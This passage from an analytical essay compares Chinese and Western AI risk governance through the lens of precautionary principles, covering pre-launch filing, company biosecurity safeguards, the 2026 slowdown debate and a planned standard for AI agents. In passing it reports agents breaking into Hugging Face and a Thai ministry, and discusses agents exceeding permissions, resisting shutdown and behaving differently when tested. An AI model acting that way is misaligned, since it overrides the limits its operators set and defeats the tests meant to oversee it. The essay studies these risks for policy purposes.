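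Governments differ most clearly in how they limit this balancing. The EU's AI Act bans some practices regardless of their economic benefit, such as AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm, and enforces the bans with fines. TC260 has a bottom line in principle, but its Framework has no comparable list of AI uses that would violate it.

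## What the two approaches imply for precaution

A government that sets a bottom line for AI safety still has to decide how much evidence to require before enforcing it. Precaution means protecting against a possible serious harm before scientists have established it. Lawyers and philosophers use the word for several rules, and a document on AI risk can support one of them without supporting the others.

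### Weak precaution, strong precaution and maximin

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which China, the United States and other governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is weak precaution, because it rules out only one reason for delay. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and the principle doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is enough.

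Strong precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. They may not use it until they have shown that it is safe enough. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, and most countries treat medicines this way. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen its trial results, even if nobody has a particular reason to think the drug is dangerous.

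The maximin rule compares options by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. It ignores likelihood altogether.

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a new AI model that might help someone cause a disaster. The figures are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

| Option | Gain | Loss if the danger is real | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |
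| Release with filters on dangerous topics | 9 | 100 | −91 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin the government withholds the model, even if the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If it compares expected costs instead, it should release the model without safeguards when that chance is below about 0.11%, withhold it when the chance is above 9%, and require the filters in between. An official who puts the chance somewhere between 0.2% and 5% therefore knows enough to require the filters.

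Weak precaution also favours the filters, because they give up $1 billion of gain to avoid $900 billion of possible loss. Under strong precaution, the model stays off the market until its developer has shown that the danger is small enough, so the result depends on what evidence is enough to show this.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. If the model in the example could have helped hospitals find tumours earlier, some patients will die because the government withheld it. Strong precaution, applied to those deaths, would forbid withholding the model as well. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because the dangers of a new technology are more vivid than the dangers of doing without it. He considers weak precaution sensible but almost too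 obvious to need stating.

Maximin has the same weakness. Suppose that withholding the model would lead a foreign rival to release a similar one without safeguards, so that the worst outcome of withholding is now a loss of 1,000. Under maximin, the best choice is then to release the model with filters. The choice changes because a new worst case was added to the list, even though the model is no safer than before.

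Defenders of precaution have replied in several ways. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 asks officials to keep precautionary measures proportionate, compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as evidence improves. This prevents paralysis, but it brings back much of the cost-benefit analysis that some supporters of precaution had hoped to avoid.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin but restricts it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up by following it, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they chose another option. He also counts only realistic outcomes. Loss of control over AI arguably meets the conditions on probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but many people would deny that it meets the condition on gains, because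 they expect AI to cure diseases. Sunstein himself accepts maximin for some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that avoiding them doesn't require giving up too much.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, proposes a test of consistency in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), under which a government has to apply the same standard of evidence to the harm it fears from a technology and to the harm its own measure might do. If a bare possibility of harm is enough to count against the technology, it is also enough to count against the measure, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. A somewhat higher standard can provide one if the evidence for only one of the harms meets it.

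Steel's reply is the most useful for comparing AI risk documents. He argues that a government can escape Sunstein's trap without exact probabilities, but it needs to know how strong the evidence is for each danger. The Report often gives that information in its passages on evidence gaps, while the Framework mostly omits it.

### Precaution in Chinese law and policy

Chinese law has a term for the precautionary principle, 风险预防原则, which literally means "principle of risk prevention". China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, lists 风险预防 among its principles, in the same article that requires officials to coordinate development and security. It can be translated as "risk prevention" or "precaution". The choice matters because prevention deals with a known risk, such as a worn brake, while precaution can mean that a government restricts an experiment before anyone has shown it to be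 dangerous.

The Biosecurity Law partly puts the principle into practice. It classifies biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk, and requires approval or filing for high- and medium-risk work. A laboratory can therefore need permission for an experiment even if there is no record of it causing harm. Chinese law has no equivalent for AI, since the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law doesn't require developers to get permission before training a powerful model.

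"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) is a broad political slogan. Xi Jinping has urged officials for more than a decade to prepare for the worst and strive for the best, and in January 2019 he gave senior officials a speech on using this approach against major risks. Like maximin, it starts from the worst case. But maximin rejects any option with a terrible worst outcome, while Xi asks officials to pursue the best outcome and have a plan ready in case it goes wrong. For example, a city following bottom-line thinking could build on a flood plain and add a levee, whereas under maximin it would probably build somewhere else.

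The third concept, "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎监管), favours permission. A State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, requires authorities to leave new technologies enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. They may neither simply ban a new technology nor leave it unregulated. Sunstein objected that precaution can forbid both action and inaction. This rule excludes both extremes by design, but it doesn't help an official choose among the options in between.

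The 2023 interim measures on generative AI call for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of risk. Chinese policy language therefore includes a precautionary principle, a worst-case slogan and a preference for tolerance, and officials can cite whichever suits the case.

### Whether the evidence dilemma favours precaution

In the Report's evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues describe a danger in acting early and a danger in waiting, and their mandate keeps them from recommending either course. The dilemma is therefore not strictly an argument for acting early, though readers could easily take it for one, and the UN panel's executive summary comes close to using it that way. The danger that early rules will be ineffective is related to Sunstein's objection, and the danger of waiting too long is the one that Principle 15 addresses.

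A government that accepts the dilemma can no longer reject a measure merely because the evidence is incomplete, since delay may itself cause harm. This is only half of weak precaution, because Principle 15 also requires the measure to be cost-effective. To judge that, officials need to know how well AI safeguards work, which is one of the subjects on which the Report finds the evidence most limited.

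Opponents of regulation can also use the Report's account of uncertainty. Someone who wants to delay a rule on biological risks can accurately quote it on how few people took part in the early uplift studies, while someone who wants the rule now can just as accurately quote it on the developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices. A frank account of uncertainty therefore makes the argument harder to win for whichever side has the burden of proof.

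The Report gives more support to maximin, though it doesn't endorse the rule. It describes loss of control as potentially extremely severe, and it calls all four of the OECD's scenarios for 2030 plausible. A government can prepare for the fastest scenario because it is the most dangerous, without needing probabilities, and arguably still meet Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic. If progress stalls instead, the government will have paid for emergency plans and security measures it didn't need. Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on what it costs, which the Report doesn't estimate.

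### What a list without likelihoods permits

A list of risks without likelihoods is a poor basis for precaution when the decision is made by comparing expected costs. In the example of the new model, the regulator had to know whether the chance of a disaster was above or below about 0.11% to decide whether the filters were worth having. A company asked to pay for the filters can reply that a disaster is unlikely, and an official who has only the Framework has no estimate to answer with.

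Yet the same list can make control easier, because an official who only has to find a harm on an approved list does not have to show that it is likely. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, summarises a September 2026 essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. Chen named six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. His argument requires only that such a fake be possible, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of data and online information.

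Almost anything is possible, so mere possibility can justify almost any precaution. Precaution on this basis fails Steel's consistency test, which requires that the standard used to justify a measure not also rule it out. For example, officials might justify tighter control of online information by pointing to possible fakes. But the control might also suppress early reports of an AI accident, which officials need in order to respond, and by the same standard that possibility should be enough to reject it. An official who wants to accept only one of these arguments needs some evidence for doing so.

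Likelihood estimates don't always strengthen the case for precaution, however. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The report acknowledges the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Suppose a loss of control would cost $100 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, while AI-enabled fraud is certain to cost $50 billion. A ranking by likelihood would put fraud first, although its expected cost is a twentieth as large. A low chance in the near term is also a doubtful reason to postpone a safeguard that takes years to build.

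Framework 3.0 gives no likelihood for the risks to human survival it lists, so it doesn't rank them lower for being unlikely. Someone who applied maximin to it would put those risks first, though the framework itself doesn't do this.

Omitting likelihoods therefore weakens one kind of argument for precaution, makes another unnecessary and leaves a third available. How officials and companies use these arguments is easier to see in their decisions.

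### Assessment and filing before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply a form of strong precaution to services that could influence public opinion. They put the burden of proof on the company, which must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. Neither Britain nor the United States had such a requirement for chatbots at the time.

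TC260's security requirements for these services, which followed in February 2024, list 31 risks in five groups. They range from content that threatens the state to discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The list gives no likelihoods, but the check before launch is still strict. This is good evidence that precaution can be strong even when a document doesn't state how likely each risk is.

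This doesn't show that the list caused the strictness, because the government chose the control before the committee specified what companies had to test for. The interim measures came thirteen months before the first edition of the Framework and about six months before the list of 31 risks.

The check also has a large gap, because the measures exempt research and development that stays inside the company. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A Chinese developer running the same kind of test on an unreleased model would not have had to file anything under these measures. Officials in 2023 were worried mainly about what chatbots would tell the public, so they placed the check at public release.

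The government now intends to extend the filing system under a new national plan for digital development, issued by the Party's commission on cybersecurity. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote about the plan in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026. It includes improvements to the filing of generative AI and new risk assessments for AI in key fields. It also includes assessment and filing for agents, for models that run on a user's own device and for services that imitate human company. This will not close the gap if the new duties begin only at public launch, because internal tests will still be exempt.

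### Extra safeguards against biological weapons

The developers that took precautions in 2025 were private companies, most of them American. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT's agent in July, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do this.

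The test these companies applied has the form of strong precaution. Anthropic's safety policy required stricter safeguards if the company could not rule the danger out. But the companies released both products with filters and closer monitoring, as in the middle row of the example. They used a demanding standard of proof to decide on a fairly mild measure, so Sunstein's objection largely doesn't apply, because the public still got the models. The burden fell mainly on users, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the filters sometimes block.

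"Could not rule out" describes likelihood poorly, but it worked well here as a trigger because the developers had decided beforehand what they would do if they could not exclude the danger. A company that had waited for a probability would have had nothing to act on. When Shanghai AI Laboratory used almost the same words about biological risks in July 2025, it was assessing other organisations' models and could not add safeguards to any of them.

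The Report did not cause these decisions, which came before its 2026 edition and are described there as evidence. The companies' decisions influenced the text, much as the interim measures influenced TC260's list.

Company precaution of this kind depends on a developer judging its own model, and a developer that wants to release has a reason to be easily satisfied. It is also no longer specifically American. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several steps that Chinese developers had taken by the beginning of December 2026:

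| Developer | Step |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | Hired outside evaluators to test V4 Pro for the risk that people could lose control of it |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed |

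Moonshot's step goes further than a filter, because a user who downloads a model can remove a filter but can't easily restore an ability the model lacks. Zhipu's staged release leaves time to notice a problem before the weights are available to everyone. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials are planning AI legislation. Framework 3.0 may have contributed, since it came out less than three months earlier and listed loss of control as a risk. The timing is also consistent with a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

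### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. The forecast includes a timeframe and a very severe outcome, but "could" leaves the likelihood open.

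Two days later a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. He didn't discuss how likely Amodei's scenario was, or whether a slower pace would make it less likely.

President Trump had already responded with a claim about likelihood. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but added that "whoever wins AI wins". According to SCSP, he later called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. By saying "won't happen", Trump put the probability at zero, which was the firmest statement about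 likelihood in this exchange. He gave no evidence for it, and he said it two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

Guo's answer does not show a considered rejection of precaution. Amodei's essay also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official pushback was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only touched lightly on slowing down.

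Events in the months before the essay make their reading more convincing. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require a slower pace. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese media gave this some coverage, but officials made no statements about it. Beijing reacted only when the proposal was combined with measures against China. This suggests that it objected mainly to containment, although its earlier silence didn't mean it agreed with slowing down.

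Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. Public statements by Chinese experts vary just as much:

- **Gao Wen**, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". According to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, which relays the South China Morning Post, he opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".
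- **Eric Xu** of Huawei argued that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should therefore build faster, as Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, reports.
- **Zhang Hongjiang**, a computer scientist and investor, wanted companies to shift effort from expanding what models can do to testing whether they are reliable and secure, in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

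Gao's remark conflicts with weak precaution only if the concern is serious and the restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the phrase "one concern or another" doesn't specify either. Xu's argument is more interesting because a country that is behind in AI does have a better chance of timely evidence, since accidents will tend to happen first in the leading countries. TC260 used this advantage when it included a case like the Hugging Face break-in in Framework 3.0. In the earlier example of acting or waiting, a better chance of timely evidence made it more reasonable to delay protection. But a follower that speeds up loses this advantage, and the warning doesn't help if the leader's accident spreads across borders.

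Both American camps faced Sunstein's problem. For Amodei the worst case was that people lose control of AI, while for Trump it was that China wins. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. Maximin gives no answer until someone decides whether losing control of AI or losing to China is worse, and Amodei complicated that decision by accepting both as worst cases. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen 2026), in the same newspaper, makes the fair point that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks.

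Xi and Trump met in Washington later in September. According to the White House, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Weak precaution most clearly supports measures like the channel, which places little burden on either government, doesn't depend on agreement about how likely the risks are, and could bring evidence sooner. Its value will depend on what each government chooses to report. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke notes.

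SCSP argues that the two countries differ because Americans debate how to balance speed with safety, while the Chinese debate how to balance speed with control. In SCSP's view, China's main worry is that AI will weaken the Party's command of information and social order, and the people who study loss of human control over AI have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. This explanation fits the filing rules and Chen Yixin's essay well. It fits the Chinese developers' recent safeguards less well, because those address escape from human control and cyberattacks, which also worry Americans.

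The way the two kinds of document express uncertainty explains very little of this episode. Beijing and Washington both declined to slow down, and both cited competition or hostility between them as a reason. The United States had no nominee on the 2026 Report's panel, so Trump's position can hardly count as an application of the Report's approach. Guo did not rely on the Framework either, whose third edition came out on the day he spoke.

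### A mandatory standard for AI agents

China's planned standard on AI agents is the best test of whether the country's lists of risks can lead to binding precaution. The Standardization Administration commissioned it as one of 29 mandatory standards in a notice dated 27 June (国家标准委 2026). The internet regulator has assigned the work to TC260, and China Mobile will draft the text with help from an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre.

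The government had decided on binding rules for agents before the July break-in at Hugging Face, the incident that did most to show why such rules might be necessary.

The notice allows 18 months to complete the standard, the longest period for any of the 29 standards, so it would be finished around the end of 2027. If the length of the tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time (2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9). The drafters have to write requirements for systems that don't exist yet, so they face the evidence dilemma whether or not they use the term. In the meantime, organisations that deploy or use agents have weaker guidance in the security guidelines that TC260 issued on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

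Xinhua's report on the standard describes information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent as an increasingly real threat, but gives no likelihoods. The standard is supposed to hold the "safety bottom line" and turn the government's red lines into requirements that testers can check, while leaving reasonable room for innovation. It would provide a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access. Regulators could then keep an agent that failed the tests off the market without proof that it had harmed anyone, which would be strong precaution.

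Some of these risks are no longer speculative. An industry digest reported in July that an attacker had used an AI agent to break into several internal systems of Thailand's finance ministry, and that the agent had done much of the work by itself. Attacks like that would call for ordinary prevention, while precaution would be the standard for rarer and more serious failures, such as an agent that resists being shut down.

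The requirement that testers can check each rule will bring likelihood back into the standard, because a test result is a frequency. Suppose the standard required an agent to stay within its permissions in 95 of 100 test tasks, by analogy with the 95% refusal rate for chatbots. An agent that barely passed would exceed its permissions about 50 times a day if it carried out 1,000 such tasks daily. That may be tolerable for an agent that books restaurants, but not for one that transfers money.

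Meeting a stricter limit is harder to prove. To show with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a failure. They would also have to assume that the agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and Framework 3.0 warns that some models don't. Strong precaution requires proof of safety, which nobody yet knows how to provide for the most serious risks.

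Chinese experts disagree about how to respond to that uncertainty. At a security conference that Economic Daily covered in July, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said the consequences are unpredictable when an agent deviates from human expectations. He recommended grading high-risk agents and setting out who is responsible at each stage. But he also proposed meeting the uncertainty of security risks with "the certainty of high-quality development" (高质量发展的确定性), as if growth were a safeguard. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, came closer to precaution. He compared past security work to putting out fires wherever they broke out, and wanted to move from repairing damage to early warning and blocking attacks in progress.

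Zhao Jingwu's article in Legal Daily addresses the burden of proof more directly than any of these statements. When an agent does damage, the cause may lie with its developer, the company that deployed it, a user who granted it too many permissions, or a stranger who planted harmful text on a web page. Zhao proposes assigning duties according to how much control each of them actually had over the risk. He also wants to stop companies from using the limits of current technology as an excuse, and to have them keep logs and audit what agents do so that people can later prove what happened.

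Those logs would help victims in court and show how often agents overstep their permissions in ordinary use. The standard's drafters could require the logs now, without knowing how likely the risks are. By the time the standard is due, regulators would have some of the likelihoods that the Framework leaves out.
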